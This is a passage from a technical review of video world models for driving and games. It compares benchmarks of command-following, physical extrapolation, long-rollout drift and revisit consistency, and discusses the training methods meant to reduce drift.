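where pₜ is the commanded position at time t, p̂ₜ is the recovered one and T is the number of positions. As an example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the command is to brake evenly to a stop over four seconds, which takes 20 metres. If the generated car ignores the command and keeps its speed, it covers 40 metres. The final error is 20 metres, and the average error over the four seconds is about 6.7 metres.

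Arai and colleagues tested Vista, an open diffusion model from 2024, and Terra, their own model, which follows GAIA-1's token-based design. Vista carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 30.7% of cases and Terra in 44.1%. On commands to curve, Vista's car often went nearly straight. The average path errors were closer, at 4.50 metres for Vista and 3.98 for Terra. Terra may have benefited from accepting a new path at every frame, whereas Vista accepts one command per round of generation and sometimes lurches when the next round begins. Terra may also have benefited from training on CoVLA, the driving dataset from which the team took the commanded paths.

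Arai and colleagues describe an example video in which the command was for the ego vehicle to slow down and stop behind another car, and the car in front stopped too. They call this causal misalignment, since a command to one vehicle should not control another. It is the same kind of fault as a traffic light that changes to suit GAIA-2's speed profile. The benchmark's scores do not reflect the other car's behavior, because they depend only on the ego vehicle's path.

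### Vista against Epona

Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (July 2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, used ACT-Bench's tools to test whether the model with better picture quality also follows commands better. The measurements illustrate the lower levels of a scheme they propose for deciding when to trust a simulator. They compared Vista with Epona, a 2025 model that generates one frame at a time, on 400 nuScenes clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres. ACT-Bench's estimator also recognises a parked car, but the test has no command to stay parked. A model that ignored its commands would perform the requested manoeuvre about one time in eight.

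| Measure | Better if | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVD | lower | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| CD-FVD | lower | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| FTD | lower | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Manoeuvre matches the command | higher | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average path error | lower | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Path error with flexible timing | lower | 97.3 | 41.5 |
| Final position within 3 m of the command | higher | 8% | 28% |
| Time for which average error stays within 1.8 m | higher | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

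Vista has better video scores, but Epona leads on every measure of response to commands. One of these measures allows for differences in timing by stretching one path in time to fit the other, so a correct turn that begins late loses little. Epona leads on this measure too, so delay alone doesn't explain Vista's errors. Epona followed commands for curves and constant speed almost every time. Vista did worse on these and handled left and right curves unequally. Both models responded poorly to commands to start or stop.

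The limit of 1.8 metres is half the width of a standard US lane. Oefinger and colleagues averaged the error over the first few seconds of each path and looked for the longest duration that kept this average within the limit. The error grew by about 1.06 metres per second for Vista and 0.53 for Epona. They interpret the result as how long the car stays in its lane, but an average can hide a larger error at the end. If the error grows steadily from zero, the final position is off by twice the average, or 3.6 metres at the limit. Some of that error may also be along the road rather than across it, since a car that is too slow can still keep to its lane. The durations of 1.6 and 3.2 seconds are therefore better for comparing the two models than for judging how long either is safe to use. With a looser limit of 3 metres, Vista lasted 2.8 seconds, and Epona stayed within the limit throughout.

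Before scoring generated video, the team checked the estimator on real clips, where its paths were off by 0.77 metres, and reproduced Vista's published score of 30.7%. The models differ in path error by almost three times the estimator's own error. Their difference in manoeuvre agreement is also too large to be due to chance, which with 400 clips would move each figure by about five percentage points either way.

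The evidence that Vista has better pictures is less secure. Its FVD lead is only 5%, though its CD-FVD lead is much larger. The test conditions also differed slightly, because the team scored Vista videos that came with ACT-Bench but generated Epona's videos itself, after converting the commands to Epona's format.

Vista had a better FVD than Epona but responded less well to commands, so a developer cannot choose a simulator by FVD alone. Two models are too few to show how often the two rankings disagree, and the cause of this disagreement is unclear because Vista and Epona differ in design, size and training data.

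### DrivingGen and VehDyn

Zhou and colleagues compared 14 models in DrivingGen, which gives a better idea of how often the rankings disagree. Seven were general video generators, two were robotics models and five were driving models. Half of the 400 test cases use internet videos from around the world, including snow, fog, floods and sandstorms. The other half come from five public driving datasets and use the car's recorded path as the target. Every model generates 100 frames from a front-camera picture and a written description, with the path as an optional extra input.

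Some of the scores address faults that FVD misses. One measures whether a vehicle keeps its colour and shape. For another, a vision-language model judges whether a vehicle that disappears has left the view naturally or simply vanished. A third score penalises violent acceleration and unnaturally tight turns. The results for seven of the models on the cases with a target path show how little these qualities go together:

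| Model | Type | FVD | FTD | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | general | 194.4 | 29.6 | 27.4 m |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | robotics | 260.5 | 56.3 | 22.4 m |
| Kling 2.1 | general, commercial | 320.5 | 23.7 | 30.0 m |
| Vista | driving | 392.8 | 27.3 | 19.7 m |
| HunyuanVideo | general | 532.9 | 21.2 | 33.8 m |
| UniFuture | driving | 654.6 | 37.2 | 20.2 m |
| VaViM | driving | 1,222 | 103.6 | 41.9 m |

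Across all 14 models, the rank correlation with path error is only 0.07 for FVD and 0.07 for FTD, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. HunyuanVideo had the most realistic set of paths but ranked twelfth at matching the target path. VaViM had the best scores for steady pictures and for vehicles that don't vanish, but the worst FVD and path error.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that general models look better but break physical consistency, while driving models move more realistically but look worse. Kling came first overall in both halves. The driving models' low path errors may partly reflect which models can accept a path as input. Some of the measured error also comes from the method, because the program has to work out the path from the video, and a bad picture can by itself produce a large error. When the program loses track, it continues the path at the last known speed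 with a little random variation, so that models with unusable videos are still scored.

FVD values from different studies are not comparable, because the score depends on the real videos in the comparison, the number of clips and how the clips are prepared. In DrivingGen, Vista scored 392.8 on the cases with a target path and 675.7 on the internet videos. It scored 151.3 in the test by Oefinger and colleagues, and 89.4 in the table of published nuScenes results in *A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (2025).

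A generated car can also follow a plausible path in a way that no real car could. Braking at the limit from 50 kilometres per hour takes about 12 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and about 33 metres on a slippery one with a coefficient of 0.3. A video in which the car stops from that speed within 12 metres on the slippery road may still look fine. To detect such errors, *VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) combines CARLA, a driving simulator that draws the scene, with CarSim, which calculates the forces on tyres and suspension. It varies the vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, friction, scene and light independently, giving 10,080 combinations with known motion. Researchers can therefore change only the friction and check whether the generated car's response changes in the right direction and by the right amount.

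In VehDyn, ten of the 12 models tested came within 20% of the reference on the shape of the path. On the tests of forces and of response to changed conditions, no model reached 92% of the reference score. Visual scores were only weakly related to these results. The good path scores can't be compared directly with the large errors in ACT-Bench and DrivingGen, because VehDyn uses only three manoeuvres on predefined routes and converts each error to a scale from 0 to 1. VehDyn's reference videos are also simulated, and a model that learned from real footage may respond differently to them.

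Evaluations now regularly include response to commands. *WorldLens*, another driving benchmark, measures it alongside picture generation, geometry, usefulness for other tasks and human preference.

### Actions that the recordings lack

A likely reason for poor response to commands is that the training recordings contain only actions people chose to take. Human drivers mostly stay in their lane, and professional *Counter-Strike* players seldom jump at random or visit useless corners. A world model can learn to predict well only the combinations of situation and action that occur in the recordings.

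Oefinger and colleagues describe this as an off-policy evaluation problem, which means judging one policy with data that another policy collected. The behaviour policy, b, produced the recordings, and here it is the human driver. The policy under test, π, is the driving software. If e(o, a) is the model's error for action a in situation o, training reduces the average

Σₐ b(a | o) · e(o, a)

whereas a test of the software depends on

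Σₐ π(a | o) · e(o, a)

If human drivers swerve in one of 10,000 similar situations and a faulty driving program swerves in one of ten, the model's error on swerves counts 1,000 times as much in the test as it did in training. If no driver ever swerved in such a situation, training places no direct constraint on what the model generates. A held-out set of human driving would not reveal the problem, because it has the same gaps, and there is no recording of what would have happened after an action that nobody took.

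Actions that are common in the training data can also mislead a model, because it learns what usually accompanies them, as GameNGen did with shots and enemies. Drivers usually brake when the car ahead brakes, so if the context does not show what that car is doing, a braking command will tend to make the model slow that car too. ACT-Bench's example, in which another car stopped when the driver's car did, fits this account. More recordings of the same kind would strengthen the association. Recordings in which drivers brake for no reason would weaken it, as would a longer history in which the other car's movement is clear.

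### Inside and outside the training range

Real driving footage makes it hard to measure how a video model behaves beyond its training data, because nobody knows exactly what the footage contains. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a simple simulator so that they would know. It produced videos of balls that move at constant speed, collide or fall under gravity. They trained diffusion models to continue a video from its first three frames, then measured the speed of the balls in the generated part. The experiments show how video models extrapolate, but they don't test response to commands because the models received no actions.

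For balls moving at constant speed, the largest of the three main models had a speed error of 0.012 when sizes and speeds were within the training range. The measuring method had an error of 0.010. When sizes or speeds were outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce error outside the range. As a mid-sized model's training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 and then 3 million videos, its error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358.

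Kang and colleagues attribute the model's mistakes to case-based generalisation, meaning that it copies the nearest training example instead of applying a general rule. In one test, the training videos contained only fast balls moving right, and the model sped up slow balls until they resembled the training examples. When the team added mirror-image videos, a slow ball moving right would sometimes reverse direction, apparently because a fast ball moving left was as close a match as any other training example. In another test, the model learned from red balls and blue squares. When the opening frames showed a blue ball, it turned into a square. Colour had the most influence on which example counted as nearest, followed by size, speed and shape.

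The model did much better when test cases fell between those it had trained on. If the training speeds left a wide gap in the middle, it shifted medium speeds towards the low or high end, but with a narrower gap it reproduced the missing speeds correctly. Broader data also helped it handle new combinations of familiar objects. In a richer simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, giving 70 possible sets. On unfamiliar sets, human judges found 67% of the videos physically abnormal when the model had trained on six sets, 18% after 30 and 10% after 60. A smaller model trained on the same 60 sets produced abnormal videos 24% of the time. These results suggest that a driving model needs examples covering a wide range of speeds, steering angles and road conditions, and that many more hours of ordinary driving would help less.

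One response to these findings is to build the rule into the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, repeated the experiments with five kinds of motion and found the same failure in a diffusion model. They then built a model that represents each frame by the positions and extents of a few features. It calculates the features' velocity and acceleration from three opening frames, and the network predicts only how the acceleration changes. Fixed arithmetic then adds acceleration to velocity and velocity to position. A ball moving at constant speed has no acceleration, so the arithmetic predicts its position correctly even at a speed absent from the training data.

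| Model | Position error inside training range | Position error outside |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 0.069 | 0.369 |
| New model without the fixed arithmetic | 0.104 | 0.273 |
| New model with ordinary image features | 0.062 | 0.151 |
| Complete new model | 0.044 | 0.057 |

After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the new model correctly predicted a blue square moving from right to left. It has 1/26 as many parameters as the diffusion model. However, it creates each frame by warping one of the opening frames, which suits a scene with one or two balls better than a street where new objects keep appearing. Li and colleagues tested it only on simple simulated objects.

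Another approach corrects an existing video generator after training. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) describes rewards for motion that has constant acceleration and is consistent with the objects' mass. In tests with higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than in the training videos, the ordinary generator's error in acceleration nearly doubled, to 6.15. The version with rewards did better on every measure. To use this method, someone must write down the relevant law, which is straightforward for a sliding block but very difficult for a pedestrian's decision to cross.

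A generator that makes physical mistakes may still have learned something about physics. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that a separate program can tell from a video diffusion model's internal signals whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the model's own output breaks the same physical law. Some of the failure may therefore arise when the model turns that information into video, in which case the output could improve without new training data.

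Kang and colleagues trained models of at most 456 million parameters from scratch on synthetic videos. Much larger models that learn from internet video cover far more situations, so fewer tests should fall outside what they saw in training. Even so, *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even leading models frequently make physical errors. In *Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video, models did worse when the outcome of one physical law set the starting conditions for another, as when a falling object hits something. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

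## Why long rollouts drift, and which training methods reduce it

Recordings of human driving leave out unusual actions. They also leave out the world model's own imperfect output, which it receives as input in every rollout. Ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, takes all past frames from recordings, so it doesn't limit the model's error when past frames are slightly smeared or too green. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

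A rollout can drift even when nothing happens in the scene. Valevski and colleagues show a 50-frame GameNGen rollout in which the player stands still, so the model only has to repeat the picture. Without any countermeasure, the picture deteriorates quickly after 20 to 30 frames.

*Clean Forcing* (2026) isolates the effect of the history. The experiment takes a partly denoised frame from a drifted rollout and runs the same frozen network on it twice, once with a clean history and once with the generated one, so any difference between the two predictions comes from the history. Across repetitions with different random noise, 89% to 99% of that difference was the same each time. Such a systematic error is worse than a random one because random errors partly cancel. Adding an error of 0.1 in a random direction at each step typically gives a total of about 1 after 100 steps, but adding 0.1 in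 the same direction each time gives 10. The same network produced clean clips when it generated all the frames together, so a lack of capacity does not explain the drift.

Errors near the start of a rollout do the most damage. *TriTD* (2026) splits the error in each new group of frames into the error the model would make with a perfect history, the extra error from the training mismatch, and the error inherited from earlier groups. Under simplifying assumptions, it derives an upper limit on the total error, in which group c out of C has the weight

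(1 − L^(C−c+1)) / (1 − L)

Here L measures how strongly the output reacts to a change in the history. In a rollout of ten groups, an error in the first group counts 6.5 times as much as an error in the last if L is 0.9, and 16 times as much if L is 1.1.

Removing the mismatch would still leave the model's basic error. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that colour shifts and blur persist in systems whose training removes the mismatch, so the mismatch cannot be their only cause.

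### Adding noise to past frames

GameNGen's training adds Gaussian noise to the compressed past frames, at a level between zero and 0.7 set separately for each example. The network receives the noise level as an input, sorted into ten bands, and has to predict the next frame without the noise. It therefore learns to correct faults in the history instead of copying them. In the toy lane-marking example, this training lowers the factor that multiplies inherited error to below 1.

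Valevski and colleagues tested the method by training one model with noise and one without, for 200,000 steps each, and comparing their rollouts with 512 held-out recordings. Without noise, the rollouts got rapidly worse after 10 to 20 frames on both PSNR and LPIPS. Training with noise prevented this collapse for the 64 frames (3.2 seconds) that the comparison covered, but the comparison doesn't show whether it would do so in longer rollouts. A developer can also add some noise to the generated history during play, though training with noise greatly improved the rollouts even without it.

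The method has a drawback. When the team edited a *DOOM* frame by hand and started the game from it, the model kept large changes, such as an added monster, but not small local ones. A network that has learned to treat small irregularities as noise cannot distinguish the real ones. A driving model could lose a pedestrian a few pixels tall in the same way.

### A separate noise level for each frame

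Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Forcing*, extended this idea to whole sequences. Their program takes a recorded clip and gives each frame its own random noise level, anywhere from none to pure noise. A recurrent network processes the frames in order and predicts the noise in each one, which makes every frame both a target and part of the history for later frames. The training loss is

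Σₜ ‖ εₜ − ε_θ(zₜ₋₁, noisy xₜ, kₜ) ‖²

where εₜ is the noise added to frame t, kₜ is its level, and zₜ₋₁ is the network's summary of the earlier noisy frames. Some training examples have a nearly clean history and others have one with hardly any information, so the network learns how far to rely on a frame at each noise level.

During generation, the program adds each finished frame to the history, labeled as slightly noisy. The network then uses the frame as a good but imperfect record, because generated frames can contain errors.

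Chen and colleagues trained the same recurrent network in three ways on *Minecraft* and on DMLab, a set of first-person mazes. The version trained with separate noise levels within each clip stayed stable for 1,000 frames, far longer than its training clips. The versions trained with teacher forcing or a single noise level for the whole clip broke down quickly. The evidence consists of low-resolution sample videos without scores.

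The same work reports success rates for a robot arm that had to swap two pieces of fruit while the researchers added visual distractions or covered the camera. The program marked the spoiled images as noisy, and the success rate fell only from 80% to 76%. A next-frame diffusion model, which had to treat the same images as accurate, succeeded 48% of the time. This supports the idea that a network copes better with bad past frames when it is told how unreliable those frames are. In a rollout, however, nobody can mark which frames are bad, so every frame gets the same small noise level.

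### Training on the model's own rollouts

Random noise poorly imitates some of the errors that models make. Suppose a generated frame is 0.02 too bright everywhere, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to each pixel. At any single pixel, the noise hides the shift almost completely. Averaged over 10,000 pixels, however, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.002, a tenth of the shift. A network can therefore still detect the wrong brightness, but training on noisy frames has not taught it to correct it. This may be one reason colour shifts are so persistent.

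Self Forcing, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains the model on the errors it actually makes. NVIDIA used it for OmniDreams, a driving world model with 2 billion parameters, and explains the procedure in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026):

1. The model generates a clip group by group, with its own earlier output as the history.
2. The program adds noise to the finished clip and passes it to two other networks. One learned to denoise real video and stays frozen. The other keeps learning to denoise the model's own clips.
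3. The difference between their predictions indicates how the clip should change to look more like real video. If the model's clips have become too green, for example, the second network predicts a greener picture than the first.
4. The program adjusts the model in that direction.

Steps 2 to 4 are called distribution matching distillation. This method doesn't need a recording of the correct next frame, which is essential because no correct next frame exists once a rollout has departed from the recording.

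This training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is an average over the clips that the model generates. Generated clips that look unlike real video are penalised, but kinds of real clips that the model never generates add nothing to the average. A model could therefore become more stable partly by avoiding unusual scenes. Developers of a simulator meant to test rare events would need to check separately whether the model still generates them.

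NVIDIA compared OmniDreams at three stages of training, using 1,000 held-out clips. At the first stage, the model generates all frames of a clip together, so later frames can influence earlier ones. Diffusion Forcing then trains it to generate video forward in time, and Self Forcing reduces the number of denoising steps to two. NVIDIA ran vehicle and lane detectors on the generated video to measure how well it followed the requested scene.

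| Training stage | FVD (lower is better) | Vehicle detection (higher is better) | Lane detection (higher is better) | Geometric error between frames (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All frames together | 26.8 | 0.378 | 0.823 | 1.83 |
| After Diffusion Forcing | 31.7 | 0.221 | 0.775 | 1.87 |
| After Self Forcing | 24.8 | 0.400 | 0.828 | 1.90 |

The vehicle score fell by two fifths after Diffusion Forcing, far more than one would expect from FVD, and Self Forcing then raised it above its original level. The geometric error, which measures whether points in successive frames fit a single 3D scene, rose slightly at every stage, although NVIDIA's text describes the final model as the best on this measure too.

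The table compares stages of one project, so it does not isolate the effect of each method. For the last stage, NVIDIA trained on 58,000 clips selected for quality and difficulty, and credits them with part of the improvement. Separating the effect of the data from that of Self Forcing would require a Diffusion Forcing model trained on the same clips.

### How speed affects stability

On an NVIDIA GB300 processor, OmniDreams takes 84 milliseconds to generate a group of eight frames in two denoising steps. At GAIA-2's 50 steps, the same frames would take about 2.1 seconds, although they cover only 0.27 seconds of driving. Using 50 steps would also slow down training on rollouts, because the model has to generate a clip for every example. A six-second clip consists of about 24 groups, which take 48 passes through the network at two steps each and 1,200 at 50. Few-step generation therefore makes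 this kind of training practical.

Using fewer denoising steps usually lowers quality somewhat, and distribution matching recovers most of the loss. In GameNGen, single-frame predictions had a PSNR of 32.58 with four steps (a typical pixel error of about 6 brightness levels) and 25.47 with one step (about 14). After distillation, the one-step model scored 31.10 (about 7). These predictions all started from real histories, so the scores do not measure whether the distilled model drifts more.

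A faster decoder also lowers quality, but the loss does not build up from frame to frame. GameNGen and OmniDreams keep their history in compressed form, so the decoder's flaws are not fed back into the model. The flaws still appear in the video that a player or driving program receives. With a lightweight decoder, OmniDreams' FVD rose from 24.8 to 45.4 and its vehicle score fell from 0.400 to 0.376. NVIDIA's headline speed of 68 frames per second depends on this decoder, but the best scores come from the slower one.

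Speed and stability can also improve together. *Training-Free Predictive Spatio-Temporal Token Pruning for Few-Step Autoregressive Video Diffusion* (2026) describes a shortcut that reuses earlier results for parts of the picture that barely change. In a 30-second example, an ordinary Self Forcing model gradually altered the colour of the background. With the shortcut, the sky stayed blue and generation was 2.45 times as fast. Reuse works best in mostly static scenes like this one. The gain would probably be smaller for driving video, where almost the whole picture changes from frame to frame.

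### Teachers that judge longer clips

The background of that example changed colour even though Self Forcing had trained the model on its own rollouts. *LongForcing* (2026) points out that Self Forcing corrects these rollouts only within a short window. The teacher, a frozen network that compares the rollouts with real video, can process clips only up to a certain length, so training does not correct errors that appear later.

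NVIDIA found this problem in OmniDreams, whose rollouts developed inconsistencies once they outlasted the training clips. Its solution was to train another teacher on much longer clips and continue Self Forcing with that. To measure the effect, NVIDIA divided 20-second rollouts into four windows and compared each window with the same set of real videos:

| FVD (lower is better) | 0–5 s | 5–10 s | 10–15 s | 15–20 s |
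|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-context teacher | 109.3 | 183.0 | 258.3 | 409.2 |
| Long-context teacher | 95.5 | 151.0 | 202.5 | 268.4 |

The long-context teacher lowered the final FVD by a third, but that score is still 2.8 times the score for the first window. FVD still rises by 50 to 66 points every five seconds, with no sign of levelling off. At that rate, the last five seconds of a one-minute rollout would score about 730, but nobody has published that measurement, and the curve could flatten. The table also lacks a score for real video in each window, which would show how much of the rise comes from ordinary changes during a drive.

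A longer teacher is expensive because the cost of attention grows with the square of the clip length, so doubling the clip roughly quadruples the cost. *HorizonDrive* (2026), by researchers from Wuhan University, the company Horizon Robotics and other institutions, proposes a teacher that extends its own clips by rollout. An ordinary teacher would drift as it did so and pass its faults on. HorizonDrive therefore starts with what its developers call rollout recovery:

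1. The base model continues a real clip for several rounds, and its errors accumulate.
2. The program takes a stretch of this damaged video as the history and the real recording that follows it as the target.
3. The model trains to produce the real continuation from the damaged history.

Training begins with badly drifted histories from late in the rollouts and moves towards milder ones. The developers chose this order because they found that early errors look similar from clip to clip, while later errors differ more. The real continuation is a sensible target only if it still fits the drifted history. In HorizonDrive, a map, boxes for other vehicles and the car's recorded movement help keep the two aligned.

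In the second stage, the recovered model becomes a frozen teacher and generates 40 frames at a time. A copy with four denoising steps, the student, generates 10 at a time and learns by distribution matching over 20 successive rounds. The developers switched recovery training on and off for each model and measured the results on the 150 validation recordings of nuScenes, which last about 20 seconds each:

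| Recovery training for | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|
| neither model | 19.24 | 141.88 |
| student only | 20.34 | 128.77 |
| teacher only | 14.44 | 107.54 |
| both | 13.82 | 92.99 |

Most of the gain came from the teacher, which supports the argument that a student cannot become more stable than its teacher. The length of the training rollouts also mattered. With both models recovered, FVD was 135.35 after training on one round, 139.28 with four and 92.99 with 20, while the car's average heading error fell from 3.39 to 3.03 to 2.60 degrees.

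HorizonDrive's developers also retrained three rival methods with the same base model, data and controls. This makes the comparison fairer than one between published scores, although the team was testing its own method, which performed best. The second dataset is also the team's own and has higher speeds and more varied scenes.

| Method | FVD on nuScenes | FVD on own dataset | Heading error on nuScenes |
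|---|---|---|---|
| Self Forcing | 161.00 | 561.11 | 3.47° |
| Self-Forcing++, a version for longer video | 147.57 | 534.36 | 3.78° |
| LongLive | 161.41 | 374.94 | 3.28° |
| HorizonDrive | 92.99 | 117.27 | 2.60° |

Without recovery training, HorizonDrive scored 141.88 on nuScenes, close to the best rival, so recovery training accounts for most of its lead there. FID for each successive group of frames stayed level for HorizonDrive over 19 groups but worsened steadily for Self-Forcing++. HorizonDrive is slow, however. Even at 256 by 512 pixels, an RTX 5090 takes 1.8 seconds to generate a group of ten frames, which covers about one second.

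The team also tested guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the controls. Strong guidance throughout distillation raised FVD to 184.06, compared with 110.81 without guidance, because colours became more and more saturated. Strong guidance early in training and weaker guidance later gave the best result. Valevski and colleagues likewise kept GameNGen's guidance scale at 1.5 because higher values produced flaws that grew during a rollout. GAIA-2 uses scales of up to 20 for rare scenes, which could make those scenes especially prone to drift in a long simulation.

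LingBot-World-Infinity combines several of these measures. In early training with clean histories, Gao and colleagues found that the model copied its context more as the context grew longer, and picture quality fell. They therefore added a second task to each training example, in which the model generates all frames together, as an ordinary video generator does. They then reduced the number of denoising steps and applied distribution matching to long rollouts of the model's own output. They credit this training for the model's stability but published no version with one measure removed, so each measure's contribution is unknown.

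### Anchoring to the first frame

OmniDreams also keeps the first frame of a session available throughout. Otherwise, its single-camera version can use only the last 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. The first frame is a real image that generation errors cannot change, so the model can keep taking colours, light and textures from it.

The opening frame can become a poor anchor when the scene changes. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds, and by then the opening frame may show a different street. If the car enters a tunnel, a correct rollout must stop matching the daylight in that frame. HorizonDrive argues that anchors of this kind transfer poorly to driving for this reason.

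The paper's own results give this argument little support. LongLive, the rival that anchors its rollouts to the opening frames, did much better than the other two rivals on the faster and more varied dataset, where an anchor should be least useful. LongLive differs from them in other ways too, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the anchor. NVIDIA published no version of OmniDreams without an anchor. OmniDreams also receives a map of lanes and vehicles at every step, which may reduce the risk that the anchor pulls the layout back towards the starting point.

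### Claims of minutes, hours and unlimited length

Developers describe several of these models as stable for minutes or longer, but their scores cover much shorter periods:

| System | Claimed duration | Period that the drift scores cover | Evidence beyond that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameNGen | several minutes | 3.2 seconds | raters compared 3-second clips from minutes 5 to 10 |
| OmniDreams | minutes | 20 seconds | developers' observation |
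| HorizonDrive | a minute or more | about 20 seconds | sample frames from a one-minute rollout |
| LingBot-World-Infinity | unlimited | no scores | sample frames from a 60-minute session |

All of these models can generate video indefinitely, because each step uses a limited history and so needs no more memory or time than the last, but the video may not stay realistic. *ABot-World-0* (2026), whose full title describes an "infinite" rollout on a desktop graphics card, reports that drift persists over long periods even after training on the model's own rollouts. Picture quality falls, identities change, and motion slows until the video freezes. A frozen video can be perfectly sharp, so a score for picture quality alone would miss this failure.

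The benchmarks also differ in duration. iWorld-Bench uses rollouts of about 5 seconds, and WBench uses 10 to 45 seconds. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), which measures colour drift, blurring and structural breakdown, uses 10 to 60 seconds. In *LongWM-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 300 tasks with prescribed controls, using rollouts of 60 to 180 seconds. They scored each quality from 0 to 100. For ten of the models, they compared the automatic rankings with those of three human judges and found a rank correlation of at least 0.90 on every measure.

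LingBot-World-Infinity, which its developers call drift-free, ranked tenth of the 12 for picture quality, with 60.4. It ranked last for keeping the main subject consistent, with 76.3, though the best model reached only 82.2. ABot-World had the lowest scores for picture quality, 50.3, and for a consistent background, 77.6. It has only 0.5 billion parameters, which may partly explain its low scores. The picture-quality score is an average over the whole rollout, so it does not distinguish a model that starts badly from one that deteriorates.

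The consistency scores also favour models whose video changes little. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 had the most consistent subjects and by far the least motion. Part of the subject score measures similarity to the opening frame, so it should also favour a model anchored to that frame, even when the scene ought to change.

Wang and colleagues then used a vision-language model to label the faults in 100 videos from each of five models, based on 20 frames per video. It found declining picture quality in 84% of Cosmos 3's videos but only 2% of those from another model, Alaya-EVOKE. However, 77% of Alaya-EVOKE's videos changed in appearance and 75% changed in geometry or layout. A viewer checking only for blur or odd colours would miss this kind of drift, in which the scene changes but the pictures stay sharp.

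## Whether generated worlds stay the same out of view

Revisit consistency means that a place or object looks the same when the viewer returns to it. A rollout can stay sharp for an hour and still lack this property, for example by replacing a street while the viewer looks the other way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this problem in LingBot-World-Infinity, whose generated world they describe as "persistent in appearance but not in identity". *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) points out that tests of short-term prediction can miss the failure, because a model that has lost information about a room can still generate a plausible one.

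Training against drift does little to prevent forgetting, because distribution matching pushes generated clips to resemble real video, and a newly invented street can look as real as the one it replaced. Kim and colleagues, who built GameGAN's memory in 2020, noted that it is hard to design a training loss that enforces long-term consistency. The data are another obstacle. He, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sekai2* that people who upload videos seldom walk back to a place they have already filmed, so a model gets little direct training in keeping one consistent. Their 2,826-hour collection therefore includes 119 hours of panoramic video that they recorded on routes with loops and repeat visits.

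Remembering a fixed place is also different from keeping track of something that changes out of view. Suppose the viewer turns away from a parked van and a passing cyclist, then looks back five seconds later. The van should be where it was, but a cyclist riding at 5 metres per second should be 25 metres further on. An exact copy of the earlier view would therefore show the cyclist in the wrong place.

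### Scoring the return to a place

The simplest test compares the frames generated when the camera returns to a place with those from the first visit. LoopBench, from *Addressable Memory for Video World Models* (2026), works this way and needs no outside footage, since the rollout supplies both sets of frames. But models follow controls imperfectly. If ten seconds of walking forward move the camera 12 metres and ten seconds of walking backward move it only 9, the two frames show the street from points 3 metres apart and will differ even if the generated street has not changed.

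*WorldRoamBench* tries to separate the two kinds of error. It gives each model a starting picture and a sequence of key presses lasting 10 to 60 seconds. Of its 1,006 cases, 211 test memory with routes that reverse themselves, such as walking forward, turning left, turning right again and walking back. The benchmark covers twelve models. Its developers operated Genie 3 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster automatically through their websites and ran ten open models themselves. Scoring takes four steps:

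1. A program estimates the camera's movement from the video and finds the moment when the model actually began the return.
2. It estimates the depth of each pixel and turns each half of the video into a point cloud, a set of points on the visible surfaces. It discards sky, water and other areas where depth estimates are unreliable.
3. It aligns the two clouds.
4. It measures how far the points in each cloud lie from the other cloud.

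The first of two scores, retention, is

min(1, σ / d)

where d is the average distance from a point in the outward cloud to the nearest point in the return cloud. The σ is the same kind of distance between two random halves of the outward cloud, so it represents the spacing of the points themselves. Retention falls when something from the first visit is missing. The second score swaps the clouds and falls when the return contains something new. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is high only if both are high. For example, if the spacing is 2 centimetres in both clouds and the distances are 5 and 2.5 centimetres, the two scores are 0.4 and 0.8 and the final score is 0.53.

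These are the first-person results for seven of the models, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Up to 15 s | 15–30 s | 30–60 s | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 80.1 | 72.2 | 61.8 | 23% |
| HY-World 1.5 | 77.2 | 67.6 | 38.1 | 51% |
| Lyra 2.0 | 73.7 | 69.5 | 53.9 | 27% |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 73.0 | 59.8 | 29.9 | 59% |
| LingBot-World-Infinity | 71.8 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 51% |
| SANA-WM | 70.8 | 46.5 | 61.0 | 14% |
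| minWM | 42.9 | 42.4 | 37.3 | 13% |
| Mean of all twelve | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 | 37% |

Memory scores fell much faster than the other scores the benchmark tracked over time. Between the shortest and longest rollouts, average visual quality fell by 13.5% and accuracy in following commands by 3.6%. LingBot-World-Infinity followed commands as well in long rollouts as in short ones, but its memory score halved.

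Genie 3 ranked first at every rollout length. Below it, rankings on short rollouts were a poor predictor of rankings on long ones. As rollouts got longer, Matrix-Game 3.0 fell from fourth place to tenth and SANA-WM rose from seventh to second. Across the twelve models, the rank correlation between the short-rollout score and the rate of decline was 0.06.

### How far to trust the scores

SANA-WM's second place is doubtful. Its score drops from 70.8 to 46.5 and then recovers to 61.0, although memory should not improve after a longer absence. Each length uses different scenes and routes, and the 103 first-person memory cases average only 34 per length, so chance or easier scenes could explain part of the recovery.

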